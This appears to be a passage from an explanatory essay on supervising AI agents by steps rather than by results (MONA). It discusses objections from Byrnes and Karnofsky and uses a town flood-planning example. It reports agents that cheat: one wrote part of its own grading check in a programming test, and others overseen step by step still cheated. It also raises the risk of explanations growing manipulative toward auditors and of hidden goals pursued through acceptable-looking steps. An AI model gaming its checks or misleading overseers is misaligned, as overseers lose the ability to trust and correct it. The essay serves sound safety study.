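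### Step-by-step feedback in mathematics

Developers faced the choice between approving steps and rewarding results in mathematics before MONA. A developer who trains a model to solve problems can reward it for a correct final answer or have someone mark each line of the working. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, argues more generally for judging the steps. For many tasks, people know which steps are needed and how to combine them, and they trust a result because of the reasoning behind it, without having seen how similar cases turned out.

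Grading only final answers can reward bad reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes correctly gets 1/4. A marker who checks only the answer gives full credit, which encourages a method that fails on nearly every other fraction. Reading the working shows the marker that there is an error and where it is.

Farquhar and colleagues credit Jonathan Uesato's team with proposing step-by-step feedback for language models in 2022, for mathematical word problems, and Hunter Lightman's team with studying it further in 2023. Marking every line by hand is laborious, and by 2024 other researchers were generating the marks automatically. Some of these methods score a line by what happens when a model continues from it. MONA rules these methods out because their marks come from results, even though they look like step-by-step supervision.

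Developers now also use the automatic checkers mentioned earlier, which look only at the final result. A checker costs little, doesn't tire, and accepts valid methods that no marker has seen before. Suppose a human marker wrongly objects to 2% of correct lines. She would mark down about a third of perfect 20-line solutions (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%), while a checker with the right answer key would mark down none.

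The case for approving each step is much weaker when the final answer is easy to check. It is stronger when people need to rely on the method again, so a right answer isn't enough, or when the agent can influence the check. In the programming test, the agent wrote part of the check used to grade it, and its results were excellent by the only measure that training used. The case is also stronger when there is no known right answer to check against, as with a flood plan for 2060.

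Developers can combine feedback on an agent's steps with feedback on its results. Forecasters in the tournament who were accountable for both their methods and their results did about as well individually as those accountable for results alone, but they could not influence how the questions were settled. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for both learns to follow a process that looks good and also scores well, which can make cheating harder to spot. In their experiments, the ordinary agents received feedback on each step and still cheated. Whether evaluators judge steps or results is a separate choice from whether later rewards count towards earlier steps.

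### Objections and replies

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes set out the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, written in 2023 about an earlier version of the idea. In that version, the AI thinks privately, up to a time limit, and then proposes a step. Auditors examine a sample of proposals before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to each one.

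His stronger complaint is that very advanced AI could lose an unlimited amount of capability, in the sense that "this kind of AGI just plain can't do anything of significance". Overseers can't sensibly approve what they don't understand, and the most valuable ideas may be ones that nobody yet understands. If the planner proposed changing how the river carries silt, using a mechanism unknown to any engineer, the residents could only reject the proposal or take it on trust.

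Defenders reply that evaluating a plan is usually easier than coming up with one, and that the agent can explain its idea before the overseer rates it. She can also spend months researching a single step during training, or use earlier AI systems as advisers. These measures would all widen the range of steps she can judge, but each has a drawback. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent explain itself makes it more likely to cheat within a step, and an overseer who uses an adviser has to trust the adviser too. The experiments so far have been too small to show how much capability remains with these measures in place. Byrnes also says that his view depends on his expectations about how advanced AI will work, and that it may not apply to systems built like today's language models.

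Another objection is that approving steps would still train an AI to propose ones that look better than they are. Byrnes thinks it would, and he expects the AI's explanations to grow more elaborate and become manipulative, then turn into disinformation wherever the auditors can't check the facts. Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested the method to him, replied that a tendency to oversell proposals isn't the kind of behaviour that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes tentatively agreed.

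That reply may be right about catastrophe, but it does little to help the town. Even if no AI escapes, the town could lose a few hundred houses because a levee protects them less than promised. There is already evidence of this failure, since the evaluators who approved more wrong answers after training were also judging single pieces of work.

A reader of the Farquhar and colleagues post raised the same worry about an agent that uses a computer, and one of the researchers answered with an example. If an inattentive overseer approves of clicking "Menu" when the agent should be booking a table, she can see the mistake at the next step and approve of going back. The agent is slightly inefficient but still books the table. He also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each click. This is a good answer for steps that people can quickly inspect and undo. A town can similarly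 reverse a zoning decision or a survey contract, but the town can't easily go back once people have moved in behind a higher levee.

The last objection is that an AI may have goals that its training never rewarded, and might choose an acceptable-looking step that commits it to a plan of its own. Byrnes considers this a massive problem that approval does not solve, and adds that long private thinking would give the AI practice in planning and in predicting its auditors. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA offers no guarantee, but they claim it removes the reward for long-range cheating, which is one cause of such cheating. Karnofsky thought this would be substantial progress because he considered the reward the likelier source of trouble, while Byrnes expected most of the danger to remain.
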